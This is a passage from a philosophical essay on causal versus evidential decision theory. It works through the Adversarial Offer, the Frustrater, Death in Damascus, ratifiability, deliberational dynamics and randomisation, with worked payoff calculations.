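The buyer can also insist that he did nothing wrong, since by his own estimate he expected to gain at least 50 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the meaning of "expected" is part of the dispute. They therefore added a version in which the buyer can first pay 20 cents not to be offered the boxes, which makes his loss certain. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz discusses that version as a problem about sequential decisions.

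But regardless of the definition, the buyer would have said even before the sale that customers like him lose 25 cents on average. He has to believe that this forecast is correct and that it gives him no reason to keep his dollar.

Lewis defended two-boxers by pointing out that the predictor had given them worse options than it gave one-boxers. The seller likewise gives better options to the customers she expects to decline, because she fills both boxes for them. But those customers buy neither box, so they gain nothing from the better options. They finish ahead of the CDT buyers only because they didn't spend a dollar. A causal decision theorist therefore can't say that the seller has rewarded the customers who decline for being irrational.

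A causal decision theorist could also accept the loss by doubting that losing money to a clever trader shows anything about rationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility also rely on such losses, showing that an agent who doesn't maximise it can end up accepting bets that together guarantee a loss. It would be odd for a causal decision theorist to accept such arguments for expected utility but ignore them when they threaten CDT. This is a good reply to someone who accepts expected utility because of these arguments. Others accept it for different reasons, as Oesterheld and Conitzer allow, and they can worry less about the seller's profits.

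Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, says that most of CDT's proponents distrust the intuitions that critics draw from cases, and he worries that the debate will become an unproductive clash of intuitions. The Adversarial Offer depends less on intuition than many such cases because its outcomes can be measured in money. We still have to decide whether losing money shows a fault in the buyer's reasoning or only his bad luck in being predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case "devastating" for orthodox CDT. I would put it more cautiously. The buyer's position is not contradictory, but he has to approve of a purchase that he expects to leave people like him worse off.

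### More than one set of credences

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest repairing CDT with the rule that let a player leave Armstrong's game. The buyer keeps a set of credences and judges each option by the credence that is worst for it. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed this rule in 1989, and a buyer who uses it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He has some excuse for keeping a set, since he may have no good reason to settle on a single credence when someone has tried to outguess him.

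Whether he declines the seller's offer depends on how wide the set is. A box is worth its price if it is full with a probability of at least one third, since a third of $3 is $1. The buyer therefore declines only if his set includes a credence below one third for each box. Suppose he is sure that he will buy something, and that the seller's mistakes always consist in naming the other box. Write s for his credence that he will buy box 1. His credence that box 1 is full is then

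0.25 × s + 0.75 × (1 − s) = 0.75 − 0.5 × s

This is below one third only if s is above five sixths. For box 2 to look like a bad purchase as well, the set must also contain a value of s below one sixth. A buyer whose credences about his own choice range only from 0.3 to 0.7 still buys, because he values each box at 20 cents or more after subtracting its price.

If his set of credences runs from certainty that he will buy box 1 to certainty that he will buy box 2, the worst case for each box is the one in which he is sure to buy it. The box is then full with a probability of 0.25, and he values it at −$0.25, as an EDT buyer does. The two buyers agree whenever the seller is at least as accurate as a coin toss. He would decline an offer from a seller who is right 75 percent of the time, but accept one from a seller who is right 60 percent of the time, because each box would then be worth 20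 cents more than its price.

The repair can fail if the buyer makes up his mind before he acts. If he becomes sure that he will decline, and thinks the seller predicts declining as accurately as any other choice, then every credence left in his set gives each box a probability of at least 0.75 of being full. Even his lowest expected gain from buying a box is then $1.25, so the rule requires him to buy. To avoid this, he has to keep his credences about his own choice imprecise until he has acted.

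He also has to give up the principle, held by some philosophers, that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets when the terms are good enough. Two bets are complementary if one wins whenever the other loses. The two boxes are roughly complementary, because whenever one is empty the other is full. Anyone with a single credence for each box obeys the principle, which is why the seller can exploit a CDT buyer. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that agents with imprecise credences should reject the principle, and that doing so protects them from certain combinations of bets that guarantee a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite him but note that those combinations are very different from the seller's offer.

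Rejecting the principle can cost money even when nobody has predicted anything. Suppose one $1 ticket pays $3 if it rains tomorrow in a distant city, another pays $3 if it doesn't, and a customer may buy only one. If his credences for rain run from 0.2 to 0.8, each ticket has a worst-case expected value of −40 cents after its price, so he buys neither. Someone with a single credence for rain, whatever it was, would buy one of them, and someone who chose a ticket by tossing a coin would gain 50 cents on average. A causalist could avoid this cost by being imprecise only about his own choices and what others have predicted about them, but he would have to explain why he treats those credences differently from his credences about the weather.

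## The Frustrater: a safe envelope against two risky boxes

Some of CDT's critics are two-boxers, so a causal decision theorist can't assume that anyone who objects to buying a box rejects causal reasoning. *Why Take Both Boxes?* (Spencer and Wells 2017) defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem but rejects the usual argument for doing so as unsound. One of its examples against CDT is the Frustrater, a game in which the exit pays a positive sum.

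The player may take box A, box B or an envelope that she knows contains $40. Yesterday a reliable predictor, the Frustrater, predicted her choice and divided $100 between the boxes. If it expected her to take one box, it put the $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Tossing a coin doesn't help her, because either she has no way to randomise or the Frustrater detects it and punishes her severely.

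| | Guessed A | Guessed B | Guessed envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Write a, b and e for her credences in the three guesses. CDT values the boxes as follows:

Box A: 100b + 50e

Box B: 100a + 50e

The two values add up to 100 × (a + b + e), which is 100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. The envelope pays $10 less than that minimum, so CDT never recommends it. This is the same one-half bound as before.

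Spencer and Wells give no figure for the Frustrater's reliability. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are split equally between the other two guesses. People who take a box then average 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50, while people who take the envelope get $40. With errors split this way, EDT favours the envelope whenever the accuracy is above about 47 percent. Random guessing among three options would be right about 33 percent of the time.

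Oesterheld and Conitzer mention the Frustrater as a close relative of their Adversarial Offer and note that it involves no expected financial loss. A player who opens an empty box leaves with as much money as she brought. The complaint against CDT is that an agent who follows it gives up a certain $40 for a gamble that usually pays nothing.

Spencer and Wells also describe a version without a predictor. A commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but she doesn't know which is which. Commuters think alike, so whichever highway she chooses is probably the congested one. But with those times, a CDT commuter with no idea which highway was clear would also take the ferry. The case matches the Frustrater only if the average time of the two highways is shorter than the ferry's. Suppose the ferry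 takes 60 minutes, the clear highway 20 and the congested one 90. Under CDT, the better highway then has an expected time of at most 55 minutes, whatever she believes about which is clear. But commuters who choose a highway average 83 minutes if nine in ten of them end up on the congested one.

### Why two-boxers might take the envelope

Two-boxers say one-boxers end up richer because the predictor gave them better options. That explanation doesn't work here, since the boxes and the envelope together hold $140 whatever the Frustrater predicted. If anything, the box-takers have better options. A player could have had $100 if the Frustrater expected them to take a box, but at most $50 if it expected them to take the envelope.

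Spencer and Wells also have a theory of why CDT goes wrong. They begin with three closed boxes. The middle one contains $9, one of the others contains $10, and the last is empty. Taking the $10 box would pay the most, but a player who doesn't know where it is should take the $9. An option's actual payoff can't determine what it is rational for her to choose if she can't be guided by it. Spencer and Wells disagree with most philosophers, who think expected utility avoids this problem because it depends only on what the agent believes and wants. They say a value can guide a player only if she has "stable access" to it, meaning that she can know that some option has the most of it, and could still know this on the supposition that she takes that option.

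In Newcomb's problem a player has stable access to CDT's values, because CDT still ranks taking both boxes highest after she decides to do it. She lacks stable access in the Frustrater, because if box A looks best, supposing that she will take it makes box B look better, and the envelope never looks best. She can choose the option that CDT ranks highest only if she doesn't expect to choose it. Spencer and Wells conclude that CDT's ranking is irrelevant to what she should do in this game, though it is still binding in Newcomb's problem.

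A causal decision theorist can reject the requirement of stable access. CDT ranks the options by the player's credences when she chooses, and it isn't obvious why that ranking should also have to stay the same after she decides. Much depends on whether following a theory means acting on its verdict at one moment or being able to endorse that verdict while acting on it.

### A dominated option

The Frustrater doesn't refute the dominance argument for two-boxing, since neither box beats the envelope in every column. Spencer and Wells use another game, the Semi-Frustrater, for that purpose. The player presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box connected to that button. The predictor has put $100 in the box it expected her not to choose and nothing in the other. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. The predictor scanned only half of her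 brain, so it is right 90 percent of the time about people who press with the right hand and 50 percent about people who press with the left.

Whatever the boxes contain, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. Yet agents who use their right hand average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while those who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells think the agent should use her left hand. If they are right, it can be rational to choose an option even when another is better in every state the agent can't influence, and the usual argument for two-boxing has a false premise.

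They replace it with a narrower principle. If a player can know that one particular option will actually pay the most, and would still know it on the supposition that she takes it, she must take it. The principle requires two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because she knows that both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the second box alone. It does not apply to the Semi-Frustrater, where she knows that using her right hand would earn $5 more on whichever button she presses, but has no stable knowledge of which button to press.

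It is less clear than this suggests that two-boxing and taking the envelope belong together. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems. Two boxes hold $200 between them, divided as in the Frustrater, and an envelope holds $40. The player can take the envelope free or pay $20 for it, and a second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expects her to pay. Paying resembles taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the player gives up a known sum for good news about the contents. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should, it seems, take this envelope without paying.

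Neither EDT nor CDT agrees. If the predictors are perfect, EDT values paying the $20 at $60, the free envelope at $40 and either box at $0. CDT always values one of the boxes at least $60 above the free envelope. A weighted average of the two theories' values never favors the free envelope either, because paying beats it when EDT has more than half the weight and a box beats it otherwise. Spencer had by then developed his own theory, partly to allow both two-boxing and taking the envelope, but it recommends paying the $20, which Borchert and Spencer count against it.

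### Solomon's reply

Solomon thinks the preference for the envelope comes from ordinary risk aversion. Many people would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100, even with no predictor involved. CDT rejects the envelope only if we assume the player is risk-neutral.

Some aversion to risk fits easily into expected utility theory. If a second $50 matters less to a player than the first, an even chance of $100 may be worth less to her than a certain $40. But the Frustrater's payoffs are meant to stand for utilities, with any such effect already included. Solomon therefore needs a player who is averse to risk in utility itself, and he uses the theory of Lara Buchak mentioned earlier. As Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises it, a rational choice depends on utilities, probabilities and the agent's attitude to risk. With outcomes ordered from the worst, u₁, to the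 best, an option is worth

u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The function r expresses the player's attitude to risk. It rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts for less. Solomon applies r to the player's unconditional credences to keep the theory causal.

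In his example, the player has a credence of 0.5 that the Frustrater guessed "envelope" and 0.25 for each box, and r(p) = p². Box A gives her a 0.75 chance of at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of $100, so it is worth

0 + 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 28.125 + 3.125 = 31.25

Box B is worth the same, and the envelope is worth 40, so she takes the envelope. A risk-neutral player with the same credences would value each box at 50.

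Solomon shows that the squared function, which wasn't invented for this game, also yields the Allais preferences, a well-known pattern that ordinary expected utility forbids. Many people prefer a certain prize of 1 to a 100-ticket lottery that pays nothing on one ticket, 2 on ten tickets and 1 on the other 89. Yet when those 89 tickets pay nothing under either option, they prefer ten tickets that pay 2 to eleven that pay 1. With r(p) = p², the certain prize has a value of 1 and the first lottery 0.9901, while the ten tickets have a value of 0.02 and the eleven 0.0121.

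Solomon argues that causal decision theorists who think such preferences are rational can adopt a risk-averse CDT and take the envelope. Those who think them irrational can reject the preference for the envelope too, explaining it as a habit of caution about money that people carry over to abstract utilities. Either way, he argues, the Frustrater raises no problem that they didn't already have.

Both answers have problems. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) point out that Buchak's theory can give different verdicts depending on how one divides up the possible outcomes, and that taking every relevant possibility into account weakens its treatment of the Allais preferences. A causalist who would rather keep ordinary expected utility can turn to Pettigrew (2020), who argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can.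 But if it does so by including the player's dislike of risk in the utilities, the boxes are no longer worth 0, 50 and 100 to her, so the Frustrater as described still counts against CDT.

The risk-averse player also takes the envelope only under some credences. Suppose she has settled on the envelope and is 90 percent confident that the Frustrater predicted this, with the rest of her credence split equally between the boxes. With r(p) = p², each box is worth 45.25 to her, more than the envelope, so she switches to a box. Solomon accepts that a player who is confident enough that the Frustrater predicted the envelope will always prefer a box, unless she cares only about the worst outcome.

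He answers by letting her credences about her own choice change as she deliberates. The boxes look better as she leans towards the envelope and riskier as she leans away from it. With a predictor that is 90 percent accurate and r(p) = p², her credences settle where all three options are worth 40 and she is about 85 percent confident of taking the envelope. At that point the theory permits her to take it, whereas Spencer and Wells wanted a theory that requires her to.

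### When the exit pays nothing

Solomon also applies his reply to a case from Andy Egan, in which the safe option is worth 0. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He values that result at 100 and his own death at −1,000, and he thinks that only a psychopath would press. If he starts out 95 percent confident that he isn't one, pressing is worth 45 under ordinary CDT. With r(p) = p², pressing is worth −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25, so he doesn't press.

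The Adversarial Offer is harder for him. A box costs $1 and holds $3 or nothing, so the buyer either loses $1 or gains $2. If q is his credence that a box is full, it is worth

−1 + 3 × r(q)

He buys whenever r(q) is above one third. If he thinks each box equally likely to be full and is sure that the seller expected a purchase, q is one half. With r(q) = q², either box is then worth −0.25, so he declines. But with the credences from Solomon's example, 0.5 that the seller predicted a refusal and 0.25 that he predicted each box, q is 0.75 and either box is worth about 0.69, so he buys. The same credences and risk function led the player to take the envelope, because the Frustrater puts only half the prize in each box when it expects her to play safe. The seller puts the full prize in both when he expects a refusal.

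Deliberating doesn't help the buyer. If the seller is 90 percent accurate and her errors are split equally between the other two predictions, his credences settle with him only about 12 percent confident that he will decline, compared with 85 percent for the envelope.

The buyer also has to be more averse to risk than the Frustrater's player does. If she thinks the boxes equally good and is sure that the Frustrater expected her to take one of them, she chooses the envelope when r(0.5) is below 0.4. She would then prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100, as many sensible people would. The buyer declines only if r(0.5) is below one third, which means he would refuse to stake $1 on a fair coin that would win him $2. The diminishing value of money doesn't explain that refusal well. It should hardly matter at stakes of a dollar, and Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, cites a theorem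 of Matthew Rabin's as strong evidence that it can't fully account for plausible levels of risk aversion.

Even then, the seller can raise the prize. At least one box always has a 50 percent or better chance of being full, so a buyer who squares probabilities values it at a quarter of the prize or more, before subtracting its price. He therefore buys whenever the prize is above $4. A seller who is right 90 percent of the time can offer $5, pay out 50 cents on average and keep the other 50 cents. She can profit from any such buyer if her accuracy is above 1 − r(0.5), which is 0.75 for a buyer who squares probabilities and 0.875 for one who cubes them. Risk aversion does protect him against a seller who is only slightly more accurate than chance, but it also makes him refuse fair chances at a profit, as in Armstrong's game.

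Borchert favours giving up precise credences about the prediction, and he thinks this defence covers Oesterheld and Conitzer's case as well as the Frustrater. Solomon's defence can't cover their case as written, because Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that the buyer is risk-neutral. Buchak's formula then reduces to ordinary expected utility, and under CDT he should buy. Solomon could still dismiss the intuition that the buyer should decline as misplaced caution, but the objection that such buyers lose money on average would remain.

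## Death in Damascus: changing one's mind and tossing a coin

Solomon let the Frustrater's player revise her credences about her own choice until they settled, a method that causal decision theorists had developed for an older case. That case is based on a story in which a man in Damascus runs into Death, who looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he already knew he would find him in Aleppo.

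Gibbard and Harper (1978) turned the story into a decision problem, Death in Damascus, by letting the man know how Death makes appointments. Death fills in an appointment book weeks in advance, using highly reliable predictions of where people will be. The man will die if he is in the city the book names for tomorrow, and otherwise he will live.

Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let Death be right 90 percent of the time, whichever city the man ends up in. Write d for the man's credence that he will stay in Damascus. His credence that Death will look for him there is then 0.1 + 0.8 × d, as in the guessing game, and CDT values the two cities as follows:

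Aleppo: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8 × d) = 1 + 8d

Damascus: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8 × d) = 9 − 8d

If he is sure that he will stay, Aleppo is worth 9 and Damascus 1, so he should leave. Once he is sure that he will leave, the values swap and he should stay. Philosophers call this decision instability. Leaning towards either city gives him evidence that the other is safer.

The man has no exit, so nobody can fault CDT for rejecting one, and EDT doesn't favor either city, since it values each at 1. But the two CDT values always add up to 10, so CDT values at least one city at 5 or more, although nine out of ten people in his position die. A trader can make money from that gap. In LessWrong's entry on *Death in Damascus*, the man chooses a city and decides whether to buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. Under CDT the better city offers at least an even chance of survival, so he values the ticket at $5.50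 or more. If Death is almost never wrong, then once the man has chosen, he thinks the ticket is worthless and will sell it back for a cent.

### Ratifiable options

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested that people should make only those decisions they would still endorse after making them. An option is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility given the credences the agent would have once he was sure of choosing it. Jeffrey wanted this test to make EDT recommend two boxes in Newcomb's problem, although he later conceded that it doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case. Paul Weirich and William Harper combined the test with CDT's formula and had the agent suppose that he performs the act, whereas Jeffrey had him suppose that he decides to perform it. The difference matters when the agent may fail to carry out his decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,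 driving through a flooded stretch of road would save time, but a driver who decides to try it may swamp the car.

In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, because it stays $1,000 ahead whatever the player expects to do. In Death in Damascus neither city is. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer in the Adversarial Offer has no ratifiable option either. The seller is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose that when he buys a box and she is wrong, she expected him to buy the other one, and that when he declines and she is wrong, she is equally likely to have expected either purchase. His values, after subtracting the price, are then:

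| What the buyer is sure he will do | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 | Value of declining | Best option under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | $0 | Box 2 |
| Buy box 2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 | Box 1 |
| Decline | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 | Either box |

If he may choose only ratifiable options, he has no permitted choice, because declining and both purchases are all unratifiable. A causal decision theorist therefore can't use ratifiability to explain why he should keep his dollar.

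The ratifiability test has a similar result for Egan's button, which kills all psychopaths. It rules out pressing, because if Paul pressed, he would conclude that he is a psychopath himself. But if he is sure he won't press, he is confident he isn't one, and pressing looks good again. According to the encyclopedia, versions of CDT with a ratifiability test escape Egan's charge that the theory leaves out what an act is evidence for, but what to do when no option is ratifiable is an open problem.

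J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have tried to solve it by making ratifiability a matter of degree. With two options, A and B, A's degree of ratifiability is the amount by which A beats B once the agent is sure he will choose A, and he should choose the option with the higher degree. This works badly when a seller offers a single box for $1 and puts $3 inside only if she predicts, with the same accuracy of 0.75, that the buyer will decline. Buying is worth 25 cents less than declining when he is sure he will buy, and $1.25 more when he is sure he will decline. Buying therefore has a degree of −0.25 and declining a degree of −1.25, so under the rule he should buy, even though buyers lose 25 cents on average.

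### Deliberating in small steps

The ratifiability test considers only someone who is already certain of what he will do. Brian Skyrms studied how the agent's credences change before he gets that far. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later developed versions of his approach, and Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the procedure they share. It goes by the name of deliberational CDT here, and it has four steps:

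1. Give each option a starting credence above 0 and below 1.
2. Use these credences to work out how likely each prediction is, and from that the value of each option under CDT.
3. Raise the credence of the better options and lower that of the worse ones, without jumping to certainty.
4. Repeat with the new credences until they stop changing.

Isaac Levi objected that an agent can't coherently assign probabilities to acts he is still choosing between. Joyce thinks he can. Betting odds may measure these credences poorly, because a bet on what someone will do can change what he does, but that is a problem with measuring them. In any case, CDT requires the man in Damascus to have a credence about where Death is. If Death's book matches people's choices, it is hard to see how he could form that credence without some idea of which way he will go.

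In Newcomb's problem the procedure ends with the player certain that she will take both boxes. In Death in Damascus, a man who starts 70 percent confident that he will stay in Damascus values Aleppo at 6.6 and Damascus at 3.4, so he becomes less confident of staying. At 50 percent confidence he values each city at 5 and has no reason to change his confidence further. If he adjusts it too much at each step, he will overshoot and swing back and forth between the cities. *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (Harper 2022) includes appendices in which Skyrms proves that deliberation about such problems converges if it is continuous or proceeds in suitably tempered steps.

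The starting credences don't affect where he ends up in this case, but they can in others. Neal describes a player in Newcomb insurance who knows that after choosing one box or two she will bet that the predictor was right. Taking one box then pays $125 if the predictor expected it and loses $75 otherwise, while taking two boxes pays $25 either way. As she leans towards one box, she becomes more confident that the predictor expected it, which makes one box more attractive. Leaning towards two boxes likewise makes two boxes more attractive. She therefore settles on whichever option she first leans towards.

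The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can use the same four steps. Suppose he starts out fairly inclined to decline, and in each round he moves a tenth of the way towards being certain of the option that currently looks best. With the same assumptions about the seller's errors as before, his credences and values change as follows:

| Round | Credence: box 1 | Credence: box 2 | Credence: declining | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 |
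|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | $0.99 | $1.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.45 | $1.01 | $1.00 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.17 | $0.64 | $0.75 |
| 40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 | $0.47 | $0.55 |

With steps of this size, he keeps alternating between the boxes without settling. If he makes the steps smaller as he goes, he ends up with a credence of one half in buying each box, and each is worth 50 cents to him. His credence that he will decline falls to zero. This would happen whatever the details of the procedure, because credences can stop changing only when every option that still has some credence is tied for best. Some box is always worth at least 50 cents by the one-half bound, so declining is never tied for best.

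### From an even split to a purchase

The buyer still has to take one of the boxes. Harper thinks CDT permits him only to choose at random, with odds that match the credences he settled on. Such an agent, in a phrase that Lu quotes, "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Joyce thinks that after deliberating fully, the buyer may pick any option to which he still gives some credence, using a tie-breaker unrelated to his reasons.

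Suppose the seller can't predict how the buyer will resolve his indecision. Whichever box he takes is then as likely to be full as empty, so he gains 50 cents on average. But he has this advantage only because her accuracy is now one half, whereas the original offer stipulated 0.75.

Now suppose she can foresee it, perhaps because she knows that he reaches for box 1 when he is torn. As long as he doesn't know which box he will take, he values each at 50 cents. But once he notices his hand moving towards box 1, its value falls to −$0.25 and the value of box 2 rises to $1.25, so he wants to switch. No decision is stable once he knows what it is, because he then prefers the other box. If he takes box 1 anyway, he loses 25 cents on average.

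Arntzenius and Joyce agree that the buyer may regret whatever he picks, but only Arntzenius counts this regret against the rationality of the pick. On Joyce's view, someone who always breaks ties to the left could lose money to this seller every day and still choose rationally each time. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both versions because they think deliberation should end with an option, not a set of odds. Their objection has some force in the buyer's case, since walking away would be a good way to stop deliberating. The procedure rules out that option but never makes him certain of another.

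### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a merchant who offers, for a small fee, to toss a fair coin for the man in Damascus. If he accepts, he goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Death can predict whether he will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land.

Wherever Death is waiting, the coin sends the man to the other city half the time, so a toss with a fee of f is worth 5 − f under either theory. If Death is right 90 percent of the time, EDT values each city at 1, so an EDT agent would pay any fee below 4. Under CDT at least one city is always worth 5 or more, which is more than the coin is worth however small the fee, so a CDT agent won't pay for the toss. About 100 of every 1,000 people who choose a city for themselves survive, compared with about 500 of every 1,000 who pay for the coin.

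Deliberating in small steps doesn't help, because the man's credences still settle at one half for each city and zero for the coin. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false, because paying for the toss is the only rational thing to do. According to Lu, most of the few papers that had discussed the case by then accepted this conclusion, and some proposed a replacement for CDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017), for example, proposed functional decision theory.

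Lu accepts Ahmed's calculation but denies that the man should pay. If Harper is right that he can reason himself into being a chance device, the merchant is selling him something he already has. He could also keep the penny and flip it himself. These are fair objections to paying, but they don't explain why he would toss a coin at all. CDT never ranks even a free toss above the better city, so a man who flips his own penny must either be indifferent or following some rule besides CDT.

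If the man can't randomise for free, Lu doubts that Death could be a good predictor of someone whose final pick seems random even to himself. Death might fit statistical models to the man's past behaviour, but meeting Death is a new kind of event, and his habits may be no guide to what he'll do. Death might instead simulate his thinking. Lu argues that the simulation would reach the even split and could go no further, because CDT doesn't determine what comes next.

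Ahmed's argument needs less predictive accuracy than both objections assume. With a fee of 0.1, EDT favours the coin whenever Death's accuracy is above 0.51, and a slight tendency among travellers to stay put might be enough for that. A simulation of the man can also continue past the even split to the way he breaks the tie. If he breaks it by some quirk of memory or posture, a sufficiently detailed copy has the same quirk. He can't predict his pick because he doesn't know what determines it, but Death may know.

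Lu's other argument compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99 percent of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker carries a gadget that can give her an electric shock, which randomises the side she kicks to and leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads her face and muscles right up to the kick. The shock makes that information useless to him and so raises her chance of scoring to one half, and CDT recommends using it. In the second case, he makes his prediction when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then only leave her with a scar. He suspects that people want to pay for the merchant's coin because they picture a goalkeeper who is still watching, although Death, like the second goalkeeper, has already made his prediction.

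This may well be part of the explanation. Most predictors in daily life are still watching us, and behaving randomly in front of them does spoil their predictions. But if the goalkeeper keeps his record with his eyes closed, kickers who use the gadget score half of their penalties, while the others score one in a hundred. Someone who thinks the man in Damascus should pay for the coin will probably think the kicker should accept the scar.

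Lu admits that causal decision theorists will do badly here if the case is possible and the man can't randomise for free. He blames the situation, saying that the man has a bad hand and CDT can't improve it. Lewis defended two-boxers in much the same way, but two-boxers had worse options than one-boxers did. In Ahmed's case, everyone who meets Death has the same three options, and exactly one city is safe for each of them. Yet the people who pay for the coin survive five times as often as those who don't.

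### A free coin and the two boxes

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer couldn't randomise in a way the seller was unable to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer who has a free, unpredictable coin. If the seller expects him to buy a box, tossing the coin to choose which one would gain him 50 cents on average.

But CDT never ranks the toss above buying the better box. If he thinks box 1 has a 60 percent chance of being full and box 2 a 40 percent chance, the boxes are worth 80 and 20 cents to him after subtracting the price, and the toss is worth 50. He is willing to toss only when the boxes are exactly tied. Even then, CDT lets him break the tie in some other way, such as alphabetically, and a seller who knows this can exploit him without his ever tossing the coin.

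The seller can also make a tie less likely by always adding a cent to box 1. Under deliberational CDT, the buyer then settles at a credence of about 50.3 percent that he will buy box 1, which lowers the amount he expects to find in it by just enough to offset the extra cent. If the theory also requires him to randomise at those odds, as Harper's version does, he makes money from any seller who can't predict the result. Orthodox CDT doesn't require him to randomise.

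The seller may punish buyers who randomise. She can't predict how a coin will land, but she may be able to predict a buyer's decision to toss it as well as any other decision. In the variant that lets a CDT buyer decline, she leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that he will toss. Let c be his credence that she predicted a toss. The two boxes' chances of being full add up to at least 1 − c, so the box more likely to be full has a chance of at least (1 − c)/2. A box is worth buying when its chance of being full is above one third, so he still buys if c is below one third, but may decline if c is higher.

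Adding the coin doesn't give him a ratifiable option in this variant. Suppose she predicts tossing as accurately as she predicts his other choices, with an accuracy of 0.75. If he is sure he will toss, each box has at most a 25 percent chance of being full, and he would rather keep his dollar. If he is sure he will keep it, both boxes are probably full, and he would rather buy. A ratificationist, who thinks agents should choose only ratifiable options, might reply that a rational agent can also hide that he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the ratificationist might then just as well claim that Newcomb-like problems are impossible or irrelevant.

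This punishment works only if the seller treats a buyer who is certain to take box 1 very differently from one who takes it 999 times in 1,000. If she could only rehearse his choice a few times, including any coin tosses, and fill the boxes according to the results, the contents would depend smoothly on his odds, and some set of odds would always be ratifiable.

The seller can restore her profit by watching for a toss instead of predicting one, and taking the money out of both boxes if she sees the buyer pull out a coin. Tossing now causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT too counts the empty boxes against tossing. If she notices 90 percent of tosses, a toss is worth −$0.70 at best. The buyer therefore never tosses, and as in the original game he buys a box and loses 25 cents on average. He would do the same even if he preferred to randomise whenever he was indifferent, because he is no longer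 indifferent.

If she can't watch him, she can go back to predicting tosses and raise the prize to make up for his suspicion that the boxes are empty. Suppose she knows he is 50 percent confident that she expected a toss. The better box then has at least a 25 percent chance of being full, so a prize of $4.50 makes it worth at least $1.125 to him. If she predicts purchases with 90 percent accuracy, she pays out at most 45 cents on average for each box she sells.

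Neal considers such penalties arbitrary. Nozick had already added one to Newcomb's problem by having the predictor withhold the million from anyone who randomises. Neal compares this to withholding it from anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. Card players and generals randomise all the time, and he sees no reason to forbid it. But using logarithms doesn't affect which boxes someone takes, whereas tossing a coin changes the odds of each purchase, which the seller is trying to predict. She also has a motive for the penalty, since a buyer who tosses an unpredictable coin costs her money. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason why detecting a toss should be less realistic than predicting a choice.

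### Randomising without a coin

Neal's claim that a ban on randomising amounts to a ban on CDT came from Newcomb insurance, which is played with a screen, a button and a clock that stops without warning. The player has decided to bet that the predictor was wrong, and is still choosing between one box and two. To calculate the odds at which she ends up, suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.8 and the transparent box holds $20. Taking one box then pays $75 whatever the predictor expected. Taking two pays $195 if the predictor expected one box and loses $5 if it expected two. The options are equally good when her credence in a one-box prediction is 0.4.

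If q is her credence that she will end up with one box, her credence in a one-box prediction is 0.2 + 0.6 × q, which equals 0.4 when q is one third. She prefers one box when q is below one third and two when it is above, so she keeps pressing the button, and the screen shows one box about a third of the time. From her point of view, her final choice is therefore random, with a one-third chance of one box. She did what CDT recommended at each moment and, without ever deciding to randomise, arrived at the same odds that deliberational CDT would have given her.

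If her choice is unpredictable, the problem is inconsistent. The predictor's guess is then independent of what she does, and with a credence of 0.4 in a one-box prediction, she can't think the predictor more than 60 percent likely to be right. But the predictor is supposed to be right 80 percent of the time. The same calculation applies to the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who has settled on an even split, and whose pick is independent of the seller's prediction, must put her accuracy at 0.5, so he can't also believe that it is 0.75.

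The contradiction depends on the pick being random to the predictor as well as to the person choosing. Neal's own example of mental randomisation shows that a pick can be random to the chooser but not to the predictor. Someone could decide to take one box if the digits of their phone number have an even sum. Few people know that sum in advance, so the result would surprise them as much as a coin toss would. But a seller who knew that a buyer chose this way could look up the buyer's number the day before and fill the other box.

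## Paying in advance not to be offered the boxes

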